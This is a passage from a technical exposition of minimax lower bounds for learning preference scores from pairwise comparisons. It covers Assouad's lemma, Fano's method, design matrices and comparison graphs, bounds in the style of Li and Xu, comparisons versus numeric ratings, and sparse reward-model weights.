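Polyanskiy and Wu also derive a version from mutual information, the average amount by which the data reduce uncertainty, in bits. A random sign carries one bit. If neighbours have a TV of at most v, the data reveal at most v bits about each sign, even to someone who knows all the others, and so at most dv bits about the whole list. A learner with only that much information must get some fraction of the signs wrong. For v = 1/2, this argument guarantees at least 11% wrong signs, while the proof by edges guarantees at least 25%. A calculation in *Lecture-29* explains the gap. Storing 50 of 100 random bits and guessing the rest gets 25% wrong on average, but the best compression of 100 bits into 50 gets only 11% wrong. The mutual-information guarantee is weaker because it must hold even if the data encode the signs as efficiently as the best compression does.

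### Unequal sides and tilted cubes

The cube can also be a box. If the candidates differ by 2t_i in direction i, and the directions are at right angles, the weighted form of the lemma for squared error is

minimax risk ≥ ½ × sum over i of t_i² × [1 − TV_i]

where TV_i is the largest TV between neighbours in direction i. A sensible choice makes every sign about equally hard to determine, with long sides where the data are poor and short sides where they are good. With 100, 100 and 10,000 votes, half-sides of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 make every neighbour TV about 0.38, and the floor is 0.0062. A cube with equal sides could reach the same TV in its best-measured direction only with half-sides of 0.01 throughout. Using the largest neighbour TV, its floor would be 0.000093, which is 67 times smaller.

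The directions of the box's sides matter as well as their lengths. Suppose a linear score has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and that n votes depend on their sum but only n/100 votes depend on their difference. Changing θ₁ alone changes the sum, which is easy to detect from the n votes, so a box with sides along θ₁ and θ₂ must have short sides. A box with sides along the sum and the difference can be long in the direction of the difference. For weights near zero, the second box gives a lower bound about 25 times higher than the first at the same total variation distance between neighbours.

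Li and Xu tilt and stretch their box in this way. Its axes are the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the comparisons, and the comparisons give separate information about the weights along each axis. The half-side along axis i is proportional to 1/√λ_i, where the eigenvalue λ_i measures how much information the comparisons give in that direction. Their bound on the KL divergence between neighbours is then the same in every direction, and they choose the overall size of the box to keep this bound at 1/2 or less.

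Assouad's lemma requires every corner of the box to be an allowed parameter, but Li and Xu's theorem caps the score gaps of the compared pairs, and some corners of a large box exceed that cap. Li and Xu pick a corner at random and use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random signs, to show that at most one corner in eight exceeds the cap if the box is small enough. They then subtract the largest loss those corners could have contributed, which reduces the lower bound from 1/4 to 1/8 of the sum of the squared half-sides.

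The same construction also gives a lower bound on the probability of a large error. The squared error due to wrong signs is at most the sum of the squared half-sides, so a tiny fraction of datasets can't bring its average up to 1/8 of that sum. Li and Xu deduce that, for every estimator, some allowed truth makes the squared error at least 1/16 of the sum with probability at least 1/15.

They also adapt the lemma to the excess log-loss, which measures how much worse the estimated scores predict new votes than the true scores do. This loss isn't a distance, so they replace the approximate triangle inequality with a direct statement of the one fact it was needed for, that no estimate can have a small excess log-loss at two distant corners.

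### Where the lemma gives too little

Assouad's lemma can give too weak a bound when the loss isn't a sum over coordinates, for example when it is the largest error in any coordinate. Two corners of a cube with side ε then have loss ε between them whether they differ in one sign or in all d. For opposite corners, the condition ℓ ≥ β × d_H therefore requires β to be at most ε/d, which cancels the factor d in the lemma. For the d-dimensional normal mean, Polyanskiy and Wu obtain a lower bound of order 1/√n on the expected largest error, while the true rate is √(log d/n). Fano's method recovers the missing factor, which is about 2.6 for d = 1,000. Li and Xu study a loss of this kind, the largest squared error in the score gap of any compared pair. They avoid Assouad's lemma and instead apply the two-point method in the direction of the worst-measured pair.

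The lemma loses more information if the learner has to get every sign right, with a loss of 1 for any mistake and 0 otherwise. Then β = 1/d and α = 1, and with a TV of 0.38 between neighbours the lemma gives a lower bound of 0.15 for every d. But in the example with 100 votes per pair, the best rule makes at least one mistake 67% of the time for three pairs and 99.9% of the time for 20.

The constant 1/(4α) also matters when data are very scarce. Polyanskiy and Wu consider estimating a normal mean that lies within distance 1 of zero, with many more dimensions than observations. Always answering zero has a worst-case squared error of 1, and the minimax risk is only slightly lower, at about 1 − n/d, so the data are almost useless. Their form of Assouad's lemma can't show this, because opposite corners are at most distance 2 apart, which limits βd to 4 and the lower bound to 1/2.

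The lemma also gives only a tiny lower bound if the data easily distinguish neighbours. The usual remedy is to shorten the sides until neighbours are hard to distinguish, but this requires allowed parameters that are close together. If a score gap must be exactly 1 or −1, majority vote finds the sign after 100 votes with an error probability below one in 100,000. The lower bound is then tiny, and so is the minimax risk, because the learner only has to choose between two well-separated values. A lower bound of order 1/n requires neighbours at a distance of order 1/√n, which a continuous range of scores provides.

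## How is Assouad's lemma applied to preference scores?

Applying Assouad's lemma to preference scores takes a few lines when the pairs of options are unrelated. When each comparison depends on several weights, the calculation uses Li and Xu's tilted and stretched box.

### Unrelated pairs

Suppose there are d pairs of options and no option appears in more than one pair, so the d score gaps are separate unknowns. Judges make n comparisons in total, n/d on each pair. Scores are in units of the noise scale (σ = 1). Let each gap be either t or −t, with t = √(d/n).

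Two neighbours differ in one gap, so only the n/d comparisons on that pair help to separate them. Each of these has a KL divergence of at most t²/2, which adds up to

KL between neighbours ≤ (n/d) × t²/2 = 1/2

Pinsker's inequality then gives a neighbour TV of at most 1/2. One wrong sign adds (2t)² to the squared distance, so β = 4d/n, and squared error has α = 2. The lemma gives

minimax risk ≥ (βd/(4α)) × (1 − 1/2) = d²/(4n)

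This is the total over all d gaps, or d/(4n) per gap. The total has one factor of d because it sums d errors, and another because the comparisons are divided among d pairs. Yao and colleagues cite a d/n rate for a loss averaged over the compared pairs, so their rate corresponds to the per-gap figure.

With d = 10 and n = 1,000, each pair gets 100 comparisons and the candidate gaps are ±0.1. The lower bound on squared error is 0.025 in total, or 0.0025 per gap, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05 in each gap. For evenly matched pairs, the MLE's approximate variance is 0.04 per gap and 4d²/n = 0.4 in total. This is 16 times the lower bound, and the ratio is the same for every d and n.

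| Pairs d | Comparisons n | Comparisons per pair | Floor per gap | Total floor | Approximate total for the MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 40 |

The approximation for the MLE is unreliable in the third row, but the lower bound still holds there. With ten votes on each of 100 evenly matched pairs, there is an 18% chance that at least one pair's votes are unanimous, which makes the MLE of that pair's score gap infinite.

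### The design matrix

The comparisons in preference data are usually related. In item ranking, comparing A with B and B with C also provides information about how A compares with C. With a linear score, a single comparison can depend on all d weights. Li and Xu (September 2026) prove lower bounds for any list of comparisons that the experimenter fixes in advance.

For one comparison between options A and B, let q be the list of feature differences, φ(A) − φ(B). The score gap is then qᵀθ, which means θ₁q₁ + … + θ_d q_d. The design matrix is the average of the d × d matrices qqᵀ over all the comparisons:

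W = (1/n) × sum over comparisons of qqᵀ

Changing the weights by a vector v changes each compared score gap by qᵀv, and the average square of these changes is vᵀWv. The votes are sensitive to a change in the direction of v when this average is large, and give no information about that direction when it is zero, because no compared gap changes. W has d perpendicular eigenvectors h₁, …, h_d, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the average squared change in the gaps for a step of length 1 along h_i.

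Li and Xu give an example with two weights and four options, whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Judges compare the first option with the second, and the third with the fourth. The score gap depends only on θ₁ + θ₂ for the first pair and only on θ₁ − θ₂ for the second. No chain of comparisons connects the two pairs, yet the votes provide information about both weights because the options share features.

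If n₁ comparisons go to the first pair and n₂ to the second, the eigenvalues are 2n₁/n along the sum and 2n₂/n along the difference. An even split of 1,000 comparisons makes both eigenvalues 1. With 990 comparisons on the first pair and 10 on the second, they are 1.98 and 0.02.

### Fitting the box to the comparisons

The box has its centre at zero and its sides along the eigenvectors. For a list of signs b, the corner is

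θ_b = δ × (b₁h₁/√λ₁ + … + b_d h_d/√λ_d)

where δ sets the overall size and the half-side along h_i is δ/√λ_i.

Flipping the sign b_i moves the weights by 2δ/√λ_i along h_i. The average squared change in the compared gaps is λ_i × 4δ²/λ_i = 4δ², which is the same in every direction because λ_i cancels.

If the gap of one compared pair changes by g, the KL divergence of one vote is at most g²/(8σ²). This follows from the variance of a vote, p(1 − p), which is the curvature that determines the KL divergence and is never more than 1/4. Li and Xu take the resulting bound for n votes from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Between neighbouring corners it gives

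KL ≤ n × 4δ²/(8σ²) = nδ²/(2σ²)

With δ = σ/√n, this is 1/2, so the neighbour TV is again at most 1/2. Any rule for guessing the signs therefore gets each one wrong at least a quarter of the time, on average over the corners. A wrong sign means that the estimate lies on the wrong side of zero along h_i, which costs a squared error of at least δ²/λ_i. Adding the directions gives

average risk over the corners ≥ (σ²/(4n)) × (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d) = σ² tr(W⁻¹)/(4n)

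The trace of the inverse, tr(W⁻¹), is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of W. For d unrelated pairs with equal numbers of comparisons, every eigenvalue is 1/d, so the trace is d² and the formula gives d²/(4n), as in the first calculation.

In the example with two weights, an even split of 1,000 comparisons gives a trace of 2 and an average risk of at least 0.0005σ². The 990–10 split gives a trace of 50.5 and raises this lower bound to 0.0126σ², about 25 times as high. Nearly all of the larger bound comes from the difference between the weights, which only ten comparisons measure.

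Other proofs use similar candidates. For item ranking, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* also stretches its candidates along eigenvectors, but it uses Fano's method instead of Assouad's lemma. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) applies Assouad's lemma to a box with a separate side length for each score, and uses the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality instead of Pinsker's.

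### Keeping the box within the allowed scores

The calculation so far leaves out the cap on score gaps. Li and Xu allow only weights for which the odds in every compared pair are at most B to 1, so the scores of two compared options differ by at most σ log B. With B = 20, for example, the better option wins at most 95.2% of the time. Some corners of the box may have gaps above this cap.

At a randomly chosen corner, the gap of a compared pair is a sum of d terms with random signs. The squares of these terms add up to δ² × qᵀW⁻¹q. To control all the compared pairs together, Li and Xu define the coherence level:

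μ = (1/d) × largest value of qᵀW⁻¹q over the compared pairs

If all the signs happen to line up, a gap can be as large as δd√μ. Random signs mostly cancel, however, and the typical size of a gap is at most δ√(μd). Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For one pair, the probability of exceeding the cap is at most

2 exp(−σ² log²B/(2δ²μd))

With M options there are at most M² compared pairs, so the probability that any of them exceeds the cap is at most M² times the bound for a single pair. If δ is larger than σ log B/√(4μd log(4M)), we reduce it to that value. The exponential is then at most 1/(16M²), and at most one corner in eight is outside the allowed class.

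Allowing for these corners halves the factor 1/4, as explained earlier, and gives Theorem 3.1 of Li and Xu:

minimax risk ≥ (σ² tr(W⁻¹)/8) × min{1/n, log²B/(4μd log(4M))}

The paper has N where this formula has n, and it leaves the constant in the theorem unspecified. The 1/8 is from the proof.

The 1/n term applies when n is at least 4μd log(4M)/log²B. Below that, the cap restricts the size of the box more than the votes do, and the bound stops rising as n falls. For the ten unrelated pairs, μ = 1, M = 20 and B = 20, so the threshold is 20 comparisons. In the example with two weights, it is 3 for the even split and 124 for the 990–10 split. Once n reaches the threshold, the box of the preferred size fits, apart from a few corners, but an estimator may still be inaccurate.

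The proof could also require every corner to respect the cap, but it could then take far more comparisons before the 1/n term applies. The largest possible gap is δd√μ, so guaranteeing the cap at every corner requires n to be at least μd²/log²B. With 1,000 options, 1,000 weights, μ = 1 and log B = 1, that is a million comparisons, compared with about 33,000 for the random-sign argument.

The formula changes when the weights have known constraints. Li and Xu mention a utility curve fixed at 0 at one end and 1 at the other, which forces some gaps to be nonzero. The box is then centred at the smallest weight vector that satisfies the constraints. If the odds there reach B₀ to 1, only log(B/B₀) of the cap remains for the box, and this replaces log B in the theorem. d counts only the directions that the constraints leave free. In item ranking, where the scores sum to zero, B₀ = 1, so the cap needs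 no adjustment.

The theorem also gives a bound in probability, which is that the squared error is large with probability at least 1/15. Let S be the sum of the squared half-sides, which is σ² tr(W⁻¹)/n once n passes the threshold. The loss from wrong signs is at most S and averages at least S/8. If the loss is at least S/16 with probability p, its average is at most pS + (1 − p)S/16. This upper bound must be at least S/8, so p is at least 1/15. For the ten unrelated pairs with 1,000 comparisons, every estimator therefore has a total squared error of at least 0.00625 with probability at least 1/15 for some allowed true scores.

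### Why the risk is infinite without a cap

To prove that the cap is necessary, Li and Xu fix a direction and let the true weights move along it without limit. Beyond some distance c₀, the sign of the score gap between each pair of compared options no longer changes. In one possible vote record, the option with the higher score wins every comparison (if two options tie, either vote will do). Each vote has probability at least 1/2, so the whole record has probability at least 1/2ⁿ, however far beyond c₀ the true weights are.

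For that record, the estimator has to report the same weights whether the truth is at distance c₀ or at some larger distance c. It must miss one of them by at least half the distance between them. Its worst-case risk is therefore at least

(c − c₀)²/2^(n+2)

For any fixed n, this grows without limit as c grows. A larger dataset increases the denominator, but without a cap, c can always be made large enough to offset that.

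The problem is more common than the factor 1/2ⁿ suggests. In the earlier example, 1,000 votes from a gap of either 10σ or 20σ are nearly always unanimous, so the worst-case squared error is at least about 24σ², compared with about 0.004σ² for the MLE on an evenly matched pair.

Theorem 3.1 doesn't show this increase. Once n passes the threshold, its lower bound is the same for B = 20 and for B = 1,000,000, because the box is centred where the pairs are evenly matched and votes are most informative. The theorem therefore describes the minimax risk well only if B is moderate. Li and Xu treat B as a constant when they discuss rates.

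### Error in predicted votes

Squared error in the weights depends on the units of the features. If a developer records a price in cents instead of dollars, its weight becomes 100 times smaller and the squared error in that weight 10,000 times smaller, although the predicted choices are the same. The excess log-loss doesn't depend on the units. It is the expected log-loss of the estimated scores minus that of the true scores, on new votes with the same mix of pairs as in the data.

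Li and Xu bound it in their Corollary 3.2. For any two allowed weight vectors θ and θ′, and any estimate, the excess log-losses at θ and θ′ add up to at least

(θ − θ′)ᵀW(θ − θ′)/(16Bσ²)

For two corners of the box, (θ − θ′)ᵀW(θ − θ′) is 4δ² times the number of signs in which they differ. Rounding the estimate to the best allowed corner then shows that each wrong sign costs at least δ²/(8Bσ²). The average number of wrong signs is at least d/8 after subtracting the corners beyond the cap. With enough comparisons for the 1/n term, the result is

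minimax excess log-loss ≥ d/(64Bn)

The inequality for large errors has half this value, d/(128Bn), again with probability at least 1/15.

Neither σ nor W appears in these bounds. An error in a direction that the comparisons measure poorly barely changes the score gaps between the compared options, so it barely changes the predicted votes. In the example with two weights, the lower bound on the excess log-loss is the same for the even split and the 990–10 split, although the lower bound on the error in the weights differs by a factor of 25. A reward model could therefore predict held-out votes well even if its weights are poor. That would matter if someone used the weights to score options unlike those in the data.

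The bound's constants are very loose. For d = 10, n = 1,000 and B = 20, the bound is about 0.000008, while the usual large-sample approximation for the MLE, d/(2n), gives 0.005. The factor 1/B is probably an artifact of the proof, at least when n is large. It allows for the most lopsided pairs under the cap, but pairs at the corners of the box become more evenly matched as n grows. If no constraints force a gap between scores, a bound without the factor of B should hold for large n.

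### The worst-measured pair

The average error over pairs can be small even when the error on one pair is large. Theorem 3.2 of Li and Xu shows how the coherence level μ affects the largest squared error in the score gap among compared pairs.

For a pair with feature differences q, the ratio n/(qᵀW⁻¹q) acts as an effective number of comparisons on that pair, including the information other comparisons provide about the same gap. In the 990–10 split, the effective numbers are 990 and 10, because neither pair provides information about the other. The worst-measured pair has n/(μd) effective comparisons, which is 10 here because μ = 50.

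The average of qᵀW⁻¹q over all the comparisons is d, so μ is at least 1. It equals 1 when every compared pair is measured equally well. Li and Xu show that μ is at most n/(d × n_min), where n_min is the smallest number of times that judges compare any of the selected pairs. With two selected pairs, giving one pair a single comparison and the other all the rest produces μ = n/2, the largest value possible. For their simulations, Li and Xu choose comparisons that make the determinant of W large, using a search procedure that guarantees a coherence level below 2.

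The proof uses two candidates, θ and −θ, where θ points along W⁻¹q for the worst-measured pair. Among all directions with the same KL bound, this one changes the gap of that pair the most. Scaling the candidates so that θᵀWθ = σ²/n keeps TV at or below 1/2 and makes the gap of that pair ±σ√(μd/n). Le Cam's two-point bound gives

worst-case expected value of the largest squared gap error ≥ μdσ²/(4n)

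This is the lower bound for a single pair, σ²/(4n), with n replaced by n/(μd), the effective number of comparisons on the worst-measured pair. For the 990–10 split, it equals 0.025σ².

At these two candidates, no other compared pair has a larger gap, so both candidates stay within the cap once n is at least μd/log²B. The logarithm of the number of options doesn't appear because there are only two candidates to check. With fewer comparisons, the cap determines the bound, which is then σ² log²B/4. A constraint on the weights again replaces log B with log(B/B₀).

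The probability version of the bound is stronger for the largest gap error than for the total error. For some allowed true scores, the largest squared gap error is at least μdσ²/n with probability at least 1/4. With ten effective comparisons, this means an error of at least 0.32σ in some gap.

In item ranking, if each comparison is treated as a one-ohm resistor between the two items, the effective number of comparisons for a pair is one divided by the resistance between its items. If judges compare A with B ten times, A with C ten times and C with B ten times, the direct comparisons of A and B count as 10 and the route through C counts as 5, for a total of 15. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) gives an upper bound on estimation error with a term for each pair that depends on the same resistance.

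A lower bound from two candidates can be too small by a factor of order log d in the squared error, as with the largest error for a normal mean. With d unrelated and equally measured pairs, μ is 1 and the lower bound is dσ²/(4n), the same as for any one of the gaps alone.

### Comparison with the Cramér-Rao bound

The Fisher information per comparison is also an average of the matrices qqᵀ, but each one has a weight of p(1 − p)/σ². These weights lie between 1/(4Bσ²) and 1/(4σ²) under the cap. The Cramér-Rao bound on the total squared error of the weights is therefore between

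4σ² tr(W⁻¹)/n and 4Bσ² tr(W⁻¹)/n

depending on the true scores. It equals the lower value if all the compared pairs are evenly matched. Apart from constants and the factor B, this is the same expression as in Theorem 3.1. The bound for a single gap likewise contains qᵀW⁻¹q, and its largest value over the compared pairs contains μd.

The table gives the results for large n. The numbers in brackets are for ten unrelated pairs with 1,000 comparisons, σ = 1 and B = 20.

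| Loss | Minimax lower bound of Li and Xu | Value from the Cramér-Rao bound for evenly matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared error of the weights | σ² tr(W⁻¹)/(8n) (0.0125) | 4σ² tr(W⁻¹)/n (0.4) |
| Squared error in the worst-measured gap | μdσ²/(4n) (0.0025) | 4μdσ²/n (0.04) |
| Excess log-loss | d/(64Bn) (0.000008) | d/(2n) (0.005) |

In the first row, the two values differ by a factor of 32. A factor of 16 comes from reducing estimation to a test and using Pinsker's inequality with this size of box, as it did for the unrelated pairs. The other factor of 2 comes from the allowance for corners beyond the cap. Neither factor depends on which pairs the judges compare. A choice of comparisons that halves tr(W⁻¹) halves both values in that row, so the minimax bound supports the standard practice of using Fisher information to choose comparisons.

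*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) derives a Cramér-Rao bound for unbiased estimators in item ranking. The bound contains the same sum of reciprocal eigenvalues. The paper suggests, without proof, that the same scaling holds for every estimator. Theorem 3.1 proves this for pairwise comparisons under the BTL model with capped gaps and enough comparisons. According to Li and Xu, the theorem improves on the best earlier lower bound for item ranking, which came from a Bayesian argument.

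Li and Xu's proof uses little that is specific to the BTL model. It requires independent observations and an upper limit (1/4 for votes) on the curvature of the log-likelihood, so they note that it extends to other generalized linear models with such a limit. *Linear Models are Most Favorable among Generalized Linear Models* (2020) shows that, among models with the same design and curvature limit, ordinary linear models have the lowest minimax risk up to a constant. A lower bound that uses only the curvature limit can't exceed the linear model's minimax risk, so it misses the extra difficulty of lopsided votes, whose curvature is far below 1/4.

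## How does the bound depend on the pairs compared and on sparsity?

Assouad's lemma needs a candidate parameter for every combination of signs, while Fano's method works with any finite set of candidates that lie far enough apart. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* uses Fano's method to show how the choice of pairs affects the error in item scores, and Yao and colleagues use it for linear scores in which only a few features matter.

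### Fano's method

A packing is a set of N allowed parameters, any two of which are at least a distance Δ apart. We draw the true parameter uniformly at random from the packing and round the estimate to the nearest candidate in it. If that candidate is wrong, the estimate misses the truth by at least Δ/2, for the same reason as in the two-point method. The worst-case squared error is therefore at least Δ²/4 times the probability p of picking the wrong candidate.

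To bound p, we count information. Before the votes arrive, the uncertainty about the true candidate is log N in natural logarithms, where one bit is log 2, or 0.69. The votes reduce it on average by the mutual information I, which leaves log N − I. But someone who sees the learner's guess needs at most log 2 to find out whether it is right and, if it is wrong, at most log N more to find the true candidate. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most log 2 + p log N. Rearranging gives Fano's inequality:

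p ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log N

The mutual information is at most the average KL divergence between pairs of candidates, which adds up over votes as before. If that average is at most K, then

minimax squared error ≥ (Δ²/4) × [1 − (K + log 2)/log N]

(Both papers print Δ²/2 in front. The rounding argument gives only Δ²/4, but the rates don't depend on it.)

The KL divergence has to stay small with two candidates but can grow in proportion to log N with N candidates, so the method works best with exponentially many candidates. We can find them among the 2^d lists of d signs by repeatedly picking a remaining list and discarding all those that differ from it in fewer than d/4 positions. By Hoeffding's inequality, each pick removes at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the 2^d lists, so we can make at least e^(d/8) picks. Coding theorists call this the Gilbert-Varshamov bound. For d = 100, it guarantees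 about 268,000 lists, any two of which differ in at least 25 positions.

Now use these lists to select corners of Li and Xu's box, whose half-sides are δ/√λ_i. As the loss, take the squared error in the score gap, averaged over the comparisons. Each differing sign adds 4δ² to the squared distance, so any two candidates have a squared distance between δ²d and 4δ²d. The KL divergence after n votes is at most nδ²d/(2σ²). With δ² = σ²/(16n), this is d/32, a quarter of the d/8 available. For d of at least 23, the bracket is then at least 1/2, and

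minimax error in the compared gaps ≥ σ²d/(128n)

If we ignore the cap on score gaps, Assouad's lemma gives σ²d/(4n) for the same loss. This is 32 times the bound from Fano's method, and the proof needs no packing. Fano's method gives no useful bound when there are few candidates, because of its log 2 term, so *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* has to use a separate set of three candidates for nine items or fewer.

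Fano's method has an advantage for losses such as the largest error in any score, and it also works when the allowed parameters don't include a full box, as with sparse weights.

### The comparison graph and its Laplacian

In item ranking, the comparison graph has a node for each of the d items and an edge for each pair that judges compare. The list of feature differences for one comparison has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The design matrix is then the Laplacian L of this graph. Its diagonal entry for an item is the fraction of comparisons that include the item, and its entry for two different items is minus the fraction of comparisons between them. For any change v in the scores,

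vᵀLv = sum over pairs of (fraction of comparisons on the pair) × (v_i − v_j)²

Suppose judges compare A with B and B with C equally often. The Laplacian is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to adding a constant to every score. The eigenvalue 0.5 corresponds to raising A's score and lowering C's by the same amount. The votes measure this change least accurately because no judge compares A with C directly. If the judges split their votes equally among all three pairs, both nonzero eigenvalues become 1. The sum of their reciprocals, tr(L†), falls from 2.67 to 2, and the large-sample error in the scores falls by 25%.

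With the eigenvalues in increasing order, λ₁ is always zero. λ₂ is positive only if the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items. If the graph isn't connected, the scores of one group of items could all shift by the same amount relative to the rest without changing any vote probability.

### Predicting votes and recovering scores

Theorem 1 of *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* bounds the squared error in the score gaps, averaged over the comparisons. The worst-case error of every estimator is at least of order σ²d/n, and the MLE attains this order. The theorem requires that the graph be connected, that each score lie within a known cap, and that n be at least of order σ² tr(L†) divided by the square of the cap. Under these conditions, the order of the error doesn't depend on the graph, just as the bound on the excess log-loss didn't depend on the design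 matrix.

The upper and lower bounds have the same order, but their constants are far apart. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper from the same group, gives explicit constants for the BTL model. If every score is within σ of zero, the minimax error is between 0.001σ²d/n and about 124σ²d/n. For evenly matched items and large samples, the multiplier of σ²d/n is close to 4.

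Theorem 2 is about the total squared error in the scores themselves, and here the graph matters. The lower bound is a constant times

(σ²/n) × max{d², largest value over d′ of (1/λ_i summed from i = 0.99d′ to d′)}

The d² term holds for every graph. Each comparison adds 2 to the trace of nL, so the eigenvalues of L add up to 2. tr(L†) is the sum of the reciprocals of the d − 1 positive eigenvalues. Since their total is fixed, this sum is smallest when they are all equal, so tr(L†) is at least (d − 1)²/2. The complete graph, in which judges compare every pair equally often, attains this minimum.

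The second term shows a weakness of Fano's method. Any two candidates in the paper's packing differ in at least 1% of the directions, but these could be the best-measured 1%, so the proof can count only the smallest reciprocals among the directions it uses. Li and Xu obtain the full trace, including for general features, by using Assouad's lemma, which counts the error from a wrong sign in each direction separately.

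For the MLE, the paper proves an upper bound of order σ²d/(λ₂n), which treats every direction as if it were the worst one. The paper conjectures that the true rate is σ² tr(L†)/n, and proves this for a related problem in which people report the score gap as a number with normal noise. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade prove better lower bounds, which confirm one side of the conjecture.

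Earlier results were looser. Sahand Negahban and colleagues studied evenly spread comparisons under the BTL model in 2012, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* points out a gap between their lower bound and the rate they could prove. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Bruce Hajek and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for some graphs. Their general bounds depend on how many comparisons each item takes part in, which is a poor measure of how well connected the graph is.

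### Good and bad graphs

The table compares four graphs, with n comparisons spread evenly over the edges of each. The third column gives the range that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves for the minimax error. The last two columns use the large-sample value for evenly matched items, 4σ² tr(L†)/n, with 100 items, 100,000 comparisons and σ = 1.

| Graph | Pairs that judges compare | Proven order of the total error | Total squared error | Comparisons needed, relative to the complete graph |
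|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every pair | d²/n | 0.20 | 1 |
| Star | One central item with each of the others | d²/n | 0.39 | 2 |
| Barbell | Every pair within each half, and one pair across | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 2.7 | 14 |
| Path | Each item with the next one in a row | Between d³/n and d⁴/n | 6.6 | 34 |

The lower bound for the star is only twice the bound for the complete graph, although the star uses 99 pairs instead of 4,950. Any two items in the star are at most two steps apart.

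On the path, each neighbouring pair gets about 1,010 votes, and the standard error of its score gap is 0.06. But the gap between the two ends is the sum of 99 such gaps, so its standard error is 0.63.

In the barbell, each of the 2,451 pairs gets about 41 votes, and only the votes on the one pair joining the two halves can be used to compare the halves. The estimated gap between the halves has a standard error of 0.31, and an error in it shifts all 50 items in one half relative to the other. This accounts for about nine-tenths of the total error. Moving 5,000 of the 100,000 comparisons to the joining pair would reduce the total error from 2.7 to 0.32. A test on new votes with the original mix of pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because only one test vote in 2,451 would compare items from different halves.

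Expanders have error of order d²/n, like the complete graph, but with few edges per item. Each item in an expander has only a fixed number of neighbours, but every group of items has many edges to the rest. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* recommends expanders for small budgets, since a complete graph on 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons to cover each pair once. The paper leaves open whether a square grid is optimal. The trace bound shows that it isn't, because tr(L†) for the grid is of order d² log d, which makes its error larger than the complete graph's by a logarithmic factor.

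The paper also reports a test of the theory on 140 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers were assigned at random to five graphs for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. The complete graph generally did best and the path worst. This is encouraging because real judges don't follow the model exactly, but, according to the paper, departures from the model can change how the graphs rank.

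### Comparisons or numeric ratings?

A rating from 0 to 100 seems to contain much more information than a choice between two options. Yet the error falls at the same rate for both. Suppose people rate each of d items n/d times, and each rating equals the score plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c. The average rating of one item then has variance σ_c²d/n. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the minimax squared error per item is also of order σ²d/n, where σ is the noise in a comparison. (The 2015 paper gives the d/n formula for the total error, but it is the error per item, as in the 2014 paper. The total is of order d²/n.)

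The choice therefore depends on the noise per answer, not on the number of items or answers. The proven constants are too loose to guide that choice in practice. Shah and colleagues use the Thurstone model, which assumes normal noise in comparisons. If the scores lie within σ of zero, their upper bound guarantees that comparisons are better only when σ is at most about σ_c/100. A large-sample calculation for closely matched items puts the threshold at σ = 1.13σ_c, so comparisons can be better even if they are slightly noisier than ratings, at least when the items are close.

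Ratings would contain at least as much information as comparisons if people compared two items by first rating each, since anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* tested this assumption in seven tasks, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to either compare or rate items. The table gives the share of wrong answers after converting ratings to comparisons. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures are rates of disagreement between workers.

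| Task | Comparisons | Converted ratings | Median time for comparisons | Median time for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of sounds | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
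| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in six of the seven tasks and took less time in all of them, although the times are for a whole task rather than a single answer. Some of the differences in error are small. Ratings did slightly better on the taglines, one of the few tasks about taste, and judging taglines is closer to judging chatbot responses than measuring circles is.

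The paper then estimated scores from five workers' answers at a time, on a scale where the largest true score is 1. For distances, the squared error per item was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with ratings. For sounds, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with ratings. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, it was 0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with ratings.

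Asking people to pick the best of several options doesn't change the rate either, as long as the number of options shown at once is fixed. That number affects only the constant.

### When only a few features matter

A reward model may have thousands of features, so an error of order d/n can require a great many labels. Yao and colleagues ask what changes if at most k of the d weights differ from zero and the learner doesn't know which. They find that the minimax error in the compared gaps is of order

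k log(d/k)/n

If the learner knew which k features matter, the rate would be k/n. The logarithm appears because the learner must also find those features. There are "d choose k" possible sets of k features, and the logarithm of that number is roughly k log(d/k).

Applying Assouad's lemma to a cube would not capture the added error from not knowing which features have nonzero weights. If we fix k features and vary the signs of their weights, we get a lower bound of order k/n, because the learner already knows which features have nonzero weights. If we vary all d signs, most corners of the cube have more than the k nonzero weights that sparsity allows.

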